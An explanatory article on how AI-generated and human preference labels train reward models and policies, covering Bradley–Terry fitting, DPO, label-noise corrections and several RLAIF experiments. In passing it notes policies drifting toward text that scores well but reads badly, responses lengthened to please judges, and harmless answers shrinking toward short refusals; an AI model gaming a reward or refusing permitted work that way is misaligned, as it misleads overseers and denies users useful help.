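# Why learners trained on noisy AI preference labels can outperform those trained on human labels

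## Preference labels, reward models and what "outperform" means

Large language models acquire most of their abilities by predicting text, and developers then train them further on judgments about which answers are good. Usually, a labeler, either a person or another model, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The recorded choice is called a preference label. Developers fit a reward model to many such labels so that it can score any response, and then train the language model itself (the policy) to write responses that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model does.

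AI labelers make mistakes, yet in several experiments some policies trained on their labels did as well as or better than policies trained on human labels. Some learners also became more accurate than the labeler that produced their training labels. Explaining these results requires looking at how training uses a label. Their significance also depends on which two things are being compared when one is said to "outperform" the other.

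### From a comparison to a label

The main reasons for collecting comparisons, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, are that nobody can write down a formula for a good answer and that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Human labelers often mark their preference on a scale, such as five points from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Reward model training commonly uses only the direction of the preference, so each training example consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The chosen response need not be correct. If both answers to a sum are wrong, a labeler can properly choose the closer one.

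An AI labeler produces the same kind of record in a different way. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) gave a general-purpose language model a prompt containing instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then the text and two candidate responses numbered 1 and 2. They took the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its next word and rescaled them to sum to one. This gives a soft label, such as 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other, which keeps some of the information that a simple choice loses. Language models tend to favor a response because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers ran every pair once in each order and averaged the results. For example, a response that gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second is labeled 0.7. In some runs, they first had the model write out its reasons, then added those reasons to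 the prompt before getting the label.

Either way, the label is a judgment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that a labeler may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. Lambert adds that wordiness, flattery of the user and a strong opening also sway labelers. Calling a label wrong therefore requires a standard to compare it with. A clean label is one that an experimenter treats as correct for a given purpose, such as a careful expert's verdict or the majority view of several people.

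### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score r. The standard way to connect scores with labels is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.2, the gap is 1. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeler will choose A 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

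The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both changes no prediction, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 on one prompt therefore does not necessarily mean a better answer than a score of 2 on another. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality. It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on fresh pairs, by how well its probabilities match actual frequencies and by the behavior it leads to.

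Fitting means choosing the model's parameters to make the following loss small on average over the labeled pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. With the gap of 1 from the example, the loss is 0.31 for a label favoring A and 1.31 for a label favoring B. Each label also pushes the gap up or down, with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave that label. A label for A widens the gap with strength 0.27, and a label for B narrows it with strength 0.73. If 73 of 100 labels on this pair favor A, the total upward push is 73 × 0.27 and the total downward push is 27 × 0.73. These are equal, so the gap stays at 1.

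Training with this loss moves the predicted probability toward the share of labels that favor A. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers the same method for image generators, derives the general result that minimizing the loss is equivalent to minimizing a standard measure of distance between the predicted win probabilities and the win rates in the data. A soft label of 0.7 for A counts as seven tenths of a vote for A and three tenths of a vote for B, which is in effect how Lee and colleagues trained on their soft labels.

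In practice, a dataset rarely has 100 labels for one pair. Most pairs have one label or a few, so the reward model combines evidence from different pairs through shared parameters. A wrong label is therefore weighed against the labels for similar pairs, and its effect on the trained model depends on what those labels have in common with it.

### Training the policy

The policy usually starts as a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Most recipes include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lee and colleagues maximized

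(1 − β) × score − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β was 0.05. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for the labeler's judgment, and a policy free to go anywhere may arrive at odd text that scores well and reads badly. There is also a way to use the scores with no further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, one of two methods that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied, the policy writes n responses to each prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

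RLHF and RLAIF can share this entire training setup and differ only in the source of the labels. Some systems use both sources. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2022 work that introduced RLAIF, the reward model learned harmlessness from AI labels and helpfulness from human ones. Lee and colleagues also tried a version with no reward model, in which the AI labeler rated each response from 1 to 10 while the policy was training.

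Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from May 2023 by Lambert's account, removes the reward model in a different way and trains the policy on the labels themselves. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the derivation. It starts from the goal of a high score with a KL penalty of weight β. The policy that best meets this goal has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(score/β) and rescales. Solving that equation for the score gives

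score = β × log(policy probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels in the gap between their scores. The Bradley–Terry loss uses this gap, so it now compares the policy's probabilities for the two responses with those of the fixed starting model and needs no separate score. For example, suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the chosen response four times as likely as it was at the start and the rejected one half as likely. The ratio between the two changes is 8, so the gap is 0.1 × log 8, or about 0.21, and the implied probability that the chosen response wins is 55%.

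DPO trains the policy directly on the labels, while the longer procedure trains a reward model on them and then uses that model to train the policy. From here on, "learner" means whichever model is trained directly on the labels.

### Three claims that share one word

"AI labels outperform" can mean three things. The first is that a learner trained on a model's labels judges comparisons more accurately than that model does. The second is that a learner trained on AI labels beats one trained on human labels, regardless of how accurate the labelers are. The third is that a learner trained on AI labels matches one trained on clean labels, so the errors in the AI labels did no harm.

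Any of these can be true while the other two are false. In the invented cases below, accuracy is the percentage of comparisons in which the labeler or learner picks the response that the clean label marks as better.

| Case | AI labeler | Learner trained on AI labels | Learner trained on human labels | Learner trained on clean labels | The only claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor labeler | 70 | 74 | 78 | 85 | Beats its own labeler |
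| Weak human labels | 80 | 78 | 74 | 85 | Beats the human-trained learner |
| Small learner | 90 | 82 | 82 | 82 | Matches the clean-trained learner |

With the poor labeler, training removed some of the errors, but human labels would still have been the better choice. With the weak human labels, the learner trained on AI labels was slightly less accurate than its labeler, and it beat the learner trained on human labels only because the human labels were worse. The small learner cannot get past 82 with any of the three sets of labels, so the fact that it does as well with AI labels as with clean ones reflects its own limits and is weak evidence of the AI labels' quality.

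Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that distinguish two of these claims. They had a weak model label examples, then trained one copy of a stronger model on those labels and another on the true labels, as a ceiling. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when the stronger model trained on the weak model's labels becomes more accurate than the weak model. They report the performance gap recovered, which is the learner's gain over its labeler divided by the ceiling's gain over the same labeler. It is 0 if the learner does no better than its labeler and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. In the poor-labeler case, it is (74 − 70) / (85 − 70), or 27%. The fraction doesn't include a learner trained on ordinary human labels, so even a high value doesn't show whether AI labels are the better choice.

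When several labelers contribute, a learner can outperform its supervision in more than one sense. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) studied a learner that fits a linear rule to numerical targets and is scored by squared error. They proved that beating the combined labels it trained on, beating the best single labeler, and matching a learner trained on clean labels are separate benchmarks, none of which implies another. For example, a learner trained on the averaged labels of one good labeler and four bad ones may be more accurate than that average but less accurate than the good labeler. Anyone reporting that a model "beat its supervision" should therefore specify whether the supervision was the combined labels or the best single labeler.

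### Yardsticks

In the table, accuracy against clean labels is assumed to be known. Real experiments seldom have many clean labels, so researchers use other measures.

The easiest measure to run is agreement with held-out human labels. Researchers set aside some human comparisons before training, then count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response the person chose. They can test an AI labeler the same way, so this is a natural measure of whether a learner beats its labeler, provided both are tested on the same pairs. The human labels also contain errors, though, so a reward model that was always right would lose points wherever the labels were wrong.

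Experiments with a gold reward use a model's scores in place of human labels. Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller reward models on 90% of the labeled pairs and kept the rest for testing. After using a smaller model's scores to select better responses or train a policy to produce them, they could compute the gold score of the results with little computation. Because reward scores have no natural zero, they shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0. This design provides plenty of clean labels and lets an experimenter add known kinds of errors, but it measures agreement with another model.

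Human comparisons of finished responses are the measure closest to what a user would notice, though people can still favor length or polish over substance. Two policies answer the same prompts, and people pick the answer they like better. A policy's win rate is its share of the picks, with 50% meaning a draw. Lee and colleagues had three raters rank the responses from several policies without ties, then computed win rates from the rankings. For harmlessness, they instead asked raters whether each response was harmless on its own, because many pairs were equally safe and a forced choice would have meant little.

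A win rate compares policies' responses, so it can show that a policy beat its labeler only if the labeling model also answers the prompts. Higher reward model accuracy also doesn't always lead to a higher win rate. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on human labels matched held-out human labels more often than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks, but people did not prefer the policies trained with them.

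### Kinds of error

The harm done by wrong labels depends on where they fall. A random error is unrelated to the content of the comparison, as when a tired labeler hits the wrong key one time in twenty. A structured error is one whose probability depends on the content, such as the topic, the length of the responses or how hard they are to tell apart. A systematic error is a structured error that consistently goes in the same direction, so collecting more labels does not remove it. A weak model's mistakes are mostly structured, and Burns and colleagues consider them much harder to deal with than mistakes spread evenly over the data.

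The Bradley–Terry loss shows why the direction of labeling errors matters. Suppose labelers compare pairs of equally good responses and choose the longer one 60% of the time. The reward gap that best fits those labels is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favor of the longer response. The correct gap is zero, but increasing the number of labels from a thousand to a million only makes the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

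## Experiments that compared AI labels with human labels

A fair comparison of AI and human labels uses the same response pairs, learner, training recipe and judge for both. In experiments that come close to this, the two kinds of labels have mostly performed about equally when the judge evaluated finished responses, with one clear advantage for AI labels, on harmlessness. Human labels have usually done better when the test was agreement with other human labels. The labelers, datasets and judges vary so much between studies that a simple tally of results would be misleading.

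### A comparison with human judges

The experiment by Lee and colleagues is the strongest evidence because people judged the results. The labeler was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model trained to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning. The learners were much smaller models from the same family, PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The researchers used three existing datasets of human comparisons: 92,000 for summaries of Reddit posts, and over 40,000 each for helpful and harmless dialogue. For each dataset, they trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on PaLM 2 Large's labels for the same pairs. They then used each reward model to train a policy, starting from the same model both times.

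Raters judged about 2,000 sets of responses. The table gives the win rates, with the figures after a correction for length in brackets.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF policy against starting model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| RLHF policy against starting model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| RLAIF policy against RLHF policy | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

The length correction matters because both policies had learned to write longer responses. The starting model's summaries averaged 132 characters, against 161 for the RLHF policy and 164 for the RLAIF policy. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to predict the choice between responses of equal length. On summaries, the correction removes more than half of each policy's margin above a 50% win rate against the starting model.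 It hardly changes the result when the two policies are compared with each other, so length does not explain why AI labels kept up with human ones. The researchers call the method imperfect because it assumes that the regression has captured how length affects raters' choices.

On harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of the RLAIF policy's responses harmless, against 76% for the RLHF policy and 64% for the starting model. After correcting for length, the figures were 91%, 78% and 64%. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that the AI labels were closer to the raters' standard. The human labels came from an older dataset, whereas PaLM 2 Large was asked which response was more harmful and given two worked examples. The harmless rate also does not measure whether responses were useful. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*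 (2025), a review of training methods, describes later findings that RLAIF sometimes made responses more harmless and less correct.

The researchers noticed few other differences between the policies' summaries. The RLHF policy sometimes added plausible facts that were not in the post, such as the writer's age, while the RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. When raters scored 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the difference between the policies was not statistically significant. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement over the starting model after the length correction.

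Two features of the design could have favored the AI labels. The researchers chose the final version of each policy from four candidates, using another language model's judgments and their own reading of a dozen examples. A model therefore partly influenced which responses the raters saw, although this applied to both policies. The labeler was also much larger than the policy, and the same review reports a critique that many of RLAIF's gains may come simply from using a far stronger model to give the feedback. Lee and colleagues found that policies also improved with a labeler no larger than the policy, which weakens the objection, but did not report a direct comparison between those policies and the RLHF policy.

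Even when AI and human labels produce equally good learners, a lower cost would be a strong practical argument for AI labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure is based on GPT-4's 2023 prices for two passes over each pair, and the human figure on a commercial service that charged about $0.11 per 50 words. The estimate excludes the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labeling. For the same money, a developer could label about eleven times as many comparisons with AI, which would reduce the effect of random errors but not of systematic ones.

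### Less accurate reward models, equally good policies

At the reward model stage, where the measure was agreement with held-out human labels, the same experiment gives a different answer.

| Labels used for training | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| AI | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |

Reward models trained on human labels were more accurate on the test labels even for harmless dialogue, where human labels had led to the less harmless policy. Lee and colleagues consider this gap natural because the test labels come from the same source as the human training labels. A reward model that learns the habits of a particular group of annotators scores higher on that group's labels, even if those habits have nothing to do with quality.

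That explanation is incomplete, because accuracy also failed to rank two reward models that had both learned from AI labels. The researchers labeled the summary data twice with PaLM 2 Large, changing only the prompt. The short prompt asked which summary was better. The detailed prompt defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and had the model reason before choosing. They then used each set of labels to train a reward model and a policy.

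| Labeling prompt | Labeler's agreement with people | Reward model's accuracy | Policy's win rate against the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 77.9% | 41% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 59% |

The reward model that was 3.7 points less accurate led to the better policy. After correcting for length, the better policy's win rate falls to 55%, but the order stays the same. This compares only one pair of policies, and the researchers say firm conclusions would need more experiments. A less accurate reward model could still produce a better policy because accuracy counts every test pair equally, including near ties where a mistake matters little. Accuracy is also measured on existing pairs, while policy training depends on how the reward model scores the new responses the policy generates.

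The figures also give mixed evidence on whether a learner can outperform its labeler. In the main runs, the reward models trained on AI labels agreed with people less often than PaLM 2 Large did on all three tasks. Two other reward models agreed with people more often than their labelers did. The one trained with the short prompt scored 77.9% against its labeler's 76.1%, and one trained on labels from PaLM 2 Extra-Small scored 66.4% against 62.7%. The researchers tested labelers and reward models on different pairs, so all of these differences may partly reflect the pairs used.

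### Small labelers that first learn from people

PaLM 2 Large labeled pairs without any training for the task. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) instead used a tiny labeler that they first trained on human labels. They chose OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters that Meta released in 2022.

Tao and Li used Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, which had about 100,000 training comparisons after filtering. They split these into two parts and used DPO to train the small model on the human labels in one part. They then labeled the other part using the score that DPO implicitly gives each response. Finally, they trained one copy of a larger policy on those AI labels and another on the original human labels for the same pairs.

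The main judge was a gold reward model built on Mistral-7B. Tao and Li repeated the experiment with two other small labelers. The table shows the average gold reward of the responses.

| Source of the labels | OPT-1.3B as learner | Mistral-7B as learner |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |

Learners trained on AI labels scored higher in five of the six comparisons. OPT-1.3B scored about 2.2 without any fine-tuning, so both kinds of label produced gains much larger than the difference between them. For this learner, that difference may be due to chance. When Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five random divisions of the data, the model averaged 4.81 with AI labels and 4.67 with human labels, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. Individual runs therefore typically differed from their average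 by about 0.35, more than twice the gap between the two averages.

Two alternative gold reward models also scored policies trained on AI labels slightly higher than those trained on human labels. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, the policies trained on AI labels won about half the time for all five learners that Tao and Li tested this way. With only 100 prompts, a true win rate of 45% or 55% could easily produce a result near 50%, so it is safer to say that AI labels matched human labels than that they beat them.

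Even a draw is surprising, because OPT-125M agreed with the human label on only 60.6% of the pairs. Its choice had the higher gold reward in nearly half of the disagreements, so many of these were not simply mistakes.

Using a larger labeler made little difference. OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B were trained on human labels in the same way as OPT-125M, and policies trained on their labels did about as well as those trained on labels from OPT-125M. Tao and Li also tested GPT-4, which they prompted as Lee and colleagues did and did not train for the task. Its labels gave slightly worse results than those from OPT-125M, probably because the trained labelers had learned what this dataset's annotators look for, while GPT-4 relied on the prompt.

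The small labeler was trained largely on human judgments of what makes a good response, so the experiment compares human labels for these pairs with a rule learned from human labels for other pairs. AI labels still came close to human labels when the labeler had been trained on only a sixteenth of the dataset. The experiment therefore makes a good case for collecting fewer human labels, but it doesn't test whether AI labels would work without any. Methods that label comparisons with no human examples, such as those that look for internally coherent judgments, need separate evidence.

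### Giving confident labels more weight

If a small model's labels are more accurate when its confidence is high, a developer could train only on its high-confidence labels. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested this on the same dialogue data. They turned the small model into a reward model, trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on 30% of the human-labeled data, and had it label the other 70%. They measured its confidence by the gap between its scores for the two responses.

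They then trained larger policies with DPO on all of the AI labels, on the most confident fraction of them, or on human labels. They measured gold reward accuracy, the share of prompts on which a gold reward model scores the trained policy's response above the starting model's. A score of 50% means no improvement. The figures below are averages over the harmless data, the helpful data and the two combined.

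| Labels used to train the policy | OPT-125M labeling for OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-0.5B labeling for Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| All AI labels | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| Most confident 75% | 67.3 | 61.0 |
| Most confident 50% | 67.8 | 64.0 |
| Most confident 30% | 70.0 | 66.9 |

The leads of 1.0 and 0.4 points in the first two rows are again too small to interpret. Each figure comes from single training runs, and the harmless and helpful test sets have about 1,900 prompts each, so a score near 66% has a standard error of about 1.1 points from the choice of prompts alone.

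The gain from keeping only confident labels is larger and appears with both pairs of models. However, it does not show that confident AI labels are better than human ones, because selecting the top 30% changes which pairs the policy learns from as well as who labeled them. The confidently labeled pairs are probably those where one response is clearly better, and human labels for the same pairs might have worked just as well. Testing this would require training on human labels for those pairs, and Afzali and colleagues do not report that comparison.

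A fixed cutoff also has to suit the dataset, and a strict one throws away most of the data. The method that Afzali and colleagues propose keeps every pair and multiplies its loss by a weight:

weight = 2 × (sigmoid(gap) − 0.5)

The gap is the labeler's score for the response it prefers minus its score for the other one. A gap of 0 gives a weight of 0, so a pair with equal scores has no effect on training. A gap of 1 gives a weight of 0.46, and a gap of 4 gives 0.96.

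The weight is easy to interpret if the labeler's probabilities are accurate. With a gap of 1, the labeler assigns its choice a 73% probability of being right. Out of 100 such labels, 73 are right and 27 are wrong. The 27 wrong labels cancel 27 of the right ones, which leaves 46.

Weighting labels this way is close to using soft labels, as Lee and colleagues did. At the start of DPO training the policy is identical to its starting model, so it implicitly gives each response a 50% chance of winning. A soft label of 0.73 then pushes with a strength of 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23, and a label with a weight of 0.46 also pushes with a strength of 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.23. Later in training, the soft label stops pushing when the policy's implied probability reaches 73%, while the weighted label keeps pushing toward certainty, though less strongly than an ordinary label would.

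Weighting did better than the cutoff. For the OPT pair, weighting scored 72.9 on harmless data, 72.7 on helpful data and 69.9 on both combined, against 72.3, 70.1 and 67.7 with the most confident 30%. When Afzali and colleagues used sigmoid(gap) itself as the weight, which gives even a pure guess a weight of 0.5, the average for the Qwen pair fell from 72.7 to 69.4. They also compared their method, which needs human labels for 30% of the data, with ordinary DPO on human labels for all of it. Training on the weighted AI labels scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. The human-label runs used no weighting, so these comparisons again can't separate the effect of where the labels came from from the effect of how training used them.

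### Where human labels won

Weighted AI labels lost only one of those eight comparisons, on the combined dialogue data with the OPT pair, where they scored 69.9 and human labels scored 71.9. Another comparison in the same paper used human labels for only the 70% of pairs that the AI labeler also labeled. Human labels then scored 71.5, weighted AI labels 69.9, and AI labels from Tao and Li's unweighted method 66.7. In the confidence experiment, which nominally used the same models and dataset, human labels scored only 64.4. This seven-point difference between two versions of the human baseline is several times larger than most of the gaps between human and AI labels.

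Small labelers do less well on summaries. Tao and Li found that AI labels did better than human labels on Reddit summaries for learners of every size, from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. When Afzali and colleagues ran Tao and Li's method on the same task with the same four OPT learners, human labels averaged 55.2 and AI labels averaged 50.0, which was no improvement over the starting models. Both teams used the same gold reward model but summarized its scores differently.

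Afzali and colleagues also tried three preference losses (DPO and two variants) with their largest OPT and Qwen learners. In twelve comparisons on the dialogue and summary data, human labels gave better results than unweighted AI labels in six and worse results in the other six. Their results on a third dataset, UltraFeedback, don't help with this question because its "human" labels are based on scores from GPT-4.

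Gold reward accuracy may also be a misleading measure here. It measures improvement over the starting model, and policies with different labels had different starting models, because each policy was fine-tuned before DPO on the responses that its own labels marked as chosen. If Afzali and colleagues compared each policy with its own starting model, as their description suggests, then labels that produced a poor starting model would have made the later improvement look larger.

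On the combined dialogue data, a Qwen2.5-0.5B labeler trained by Tao and Li's method agreed with the human labels 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet a policy with 14 billion parameters trained on unweighted labels from this method scored 81.4, while the same policy trained on human labels scored 78.8. This result is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that the score reflects how well labels convey human preferences. Perhaps the method's labels carried useful information that agreement with people does not measure. Much of the score may also come from the training procedure and depend little on the labels.

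Human labels have a more consistent advantage on tests of accuracy. In Burns and colleagues' reward modeling experiments, learners trained on the original labels were clearly more accurate than learners trained on a weak model's labels. Tao and Li argue that this result conflicts with theirs because human preferences are noisy, which makes accuracy on a human test set a questionable measure. Lee and colleagues' results for reward models and policies are consistent with that argument. However, a gold reward is not necessarily a better measure, because a gold reward model has its own biases and may share some of them with an AI labeler.

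### Mixing human and AI labels

Developers can also combine AI and human labels. The simplest way is to train one reward model on both sets, which Lee and colleagues tried for summaries. The resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained with human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and raters had no clear preference when comparing the two policies' summaries side by side.

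Adding AI labels to human labels may not help, because the AI labels can be biased. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that people prefer the first of two responses and the probability that the AI labeler does. Suppose that people prefer a response 80% of the time and the AI labeler prefers it 60% of the time. A reward model trained on equal numbers of both labels will move toward 70%. Human labels alone would give a noisier estimate, but it would center on 80%. Pooling therefore helps only when the reduction in noise outweighs the bias, which is most likely when human labels are scarce.

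*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took a more elaborate approach that divided the labeling between people and language models. The team started with 40 million public comparisons, many with labels of doubtful quality. People checked a small set under a strict protocol. Language models labeled a much larger set, using similar pairs that people had already labeled as examples in each prompt. The team trained a reward model on the models' labels, tested it on the human labels, and looked for more pairs like those it had got wrong. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the team continued without new human labels, and it kept 26 million comparisons in the end.

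The researchers tested the first round on its own to find out which parts of this process mattered. They compared reward models by their average score on a set of benchmarks. Using language models alone to filter the data added 0.1 points, which the researchers say may be within the margin of error. Human checking added 2.3 points over the initial reward model. Showing the language models similar human-labeled examples added 0.9 points over plain AI labeling.

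A second test varied how the people worked, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0.

| What annotators had to work with | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus notes on the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models as aids | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Annotators who only read two responses and chose one added almost nothing. Their gain of 0.4 points is smaller than the difference of up to 0.6 points that the researchers found between the datasets they gave to the three conditions. The large gain came when annotators could look up facts and have a model run code, while remaining responsible for the final choice. In the earlier comparisons, crowdworkers chose between two dialogue responses, which is probably closer to the first row than to the third. AI labels that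 match those crowdworkers' labels may still be much worse than careful human labels. The best human labels here were also made with help from AI, so human and AI labels are not fully separate categories.

More data helped once people had set the standard for it. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve on the initial reward model, but adding comparisons that had passed the automatic checks did. The largest gains came in the later stage, when the team used the most data and no new human labels. This is good evidence that a modest amount of careful human work can make a large volume of AI labeling useful. It is weaker evidence about how policies would compare, because the team tested each component on reward model benchmarks.

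Afzali and colleagues used one of Liu and colleagues' reward models as the gold reward model for their dialogue experiments, so their measure of quality on that data reflects a mixture of human and AI labels.

### Newer labelers

The direct comparisons used AI labelers from 2024 or earlier, and current models are far more capable. It is unclear from these results how much a stronger labeler would change the outcome. When Lee and colleagues tested two prompts, better labels led to a better policy, but Tao and Li found that a much larger labeler made almost no difference.

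More recent experiments tend to change several things at once. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary DPO on existing datasets of human-labelled pairs with an online version in which the policy writes new pairs during training and a language model labels them. GPT-4-Turbo judged the results against reference responses. The online version raised the win rate from 67% to 78% on summaries, from 81% to 90% on helpful dialogue and from 78% to 84% on harmless dialogue.

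These gains over three repeated runs are sizable, but they can't be credited to the labels alone, because the online policy also learned from fresh examples of its own writing, which may help regardless of who labels them. The average helpful response also grew from 275 characters to 654 and the average summary from 160 to 207, while the average harmless response shrank from 115 to 45, about the length of a short refusal. AI labelers have a practical advantage because they can label new responses throughout training, which would be slow and expensive with people, but He and colleagues did not test whether each AI label was as good as a person's.

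Other experiments used no human labels. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, used Llama-3.3-70B to label pairs for learners with up to 32 billion parameters. With the smallest learner, Gemma-1-2B, GPT-4o preferred policies trained with conventional RLAIF to the base model 83% of the time on harmlessness, 86% on helpfulness and 80% on summaries. Presenting easy pairs before hard ones raised these figures to 92%, 93% and 88%. AI labels improved the policies, but the experiments can't show whether human labels would have improved them more, because they included no policy trained on human labels.

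### Which claims the experiments support

Most of these experiments test whether AI labels can match or beat ordinary human labels. Few compare a learner with its own labeler on the same pairs, and only the Skywork experiments include human labels made carefully enough to treat as clean.

| Study | Learner beats its own labeler | AI labels beat human labels | AI labels match clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
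| Lee and colleagues | Mixed; tested on different pairs | Yes on harmlessness; draws on summaries and helpfulness | Not tested |
| Tao and Li | Not tested | Roughly a draw, according to model judges | Not tested |
| Afzali and colleagues | Not tested | Mixed without weighting; mostly yes with it, according to model judges | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | Not tested | No; human checking improved reward models more | No; AI labels alone fell well short |
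| He and colleagues | Not tested | Yes, but the AI labels also covered newer responses | Not tested |

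## Random errors: how a reward model averages them out

A learner can outperform its own labeler when the labeler's errors are random. Suppose a labeler always knows the better response but presses the wrong key three times in ten, so its labels are 70% accurate. In 100 comparisons between a response that answers the question and one that doesn't, about 70 labels push up the score for answering and about 30 push it down. Because more labels push the score up than down, the trained reward model prefers the response that answers in all 100 cases.

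Averaging works even with one label per pair, because the reward model pools evidence from similar pairs, but it needs enough labels. With only ten such comparisons, the wrong labels would outnumber the right ones about 5% of the time and tie with them another 10% of the time.

### What flips do to the score gap

Let p be the probability that a clean label favors response A over response B, and let e be the flip rate, the probability that an error reverses the label. A noisy label favors A if the clean label did and no flip occurred, or if the clean label favored B and a flip occurred:

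observed probability = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

observed probability − 1/2 = (1 − 2e) × (p − 1/2)

If e is below 1/2, then 1 − 2e is positive, so the observed probability stays on the same side of 1/2 as p. The better response is still more likely to be preferred, but by a smaller margin. At e = 1/2, either response in a pair is equally likely to be preferred, and above that, the worse response is more likely to be preferred.

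The table follows one pair for which 90% of clean labels favor A. The last column uses a rule explained further on.

| Flip rate | Labels favoring A | Score gap that fits them | Clean labels that 10,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 6,400 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 3,600 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 1,600 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 400 |
| 45% | 54% | 0.16 | 100 |

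Large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. With 20% flips, a small gap keeps about 60% of its size, but no gap can exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, because at most 80% of the labels can favor the better response. This uneven shrinkage causes a slight misfit. Clean Bradley–Terry gaps add up, so if A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, A leads C by 4.40. With 20% flips, the three gaps become 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. No set of scores can match all three exactly, so the reward model can only approximate them, but each gap still favors the better response.

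### Correcting the loss

The flip model is much older than language models. Angluin and Laird, in *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988), showed that a learner can still find a good rule from randomly flipped labels if the flip rate is below one half, by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. Natarajan and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), showed how to correct an ordinary loss function so that the flips cancel on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the same correction to preference labels:

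corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(label as recorded) − e × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

In the earlier example, the score gap is 1, and the ordinary loss is 0.31 for a label favoring A and 1.31 for one favoring B. With a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss is −0.02 for a label favoring A and 1.65 for one favoring B. If the clean label favors A, the noisy label will too 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, or 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss for the clean label. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that this holds for any gap, and the correction works for reward models as well as for DPO.

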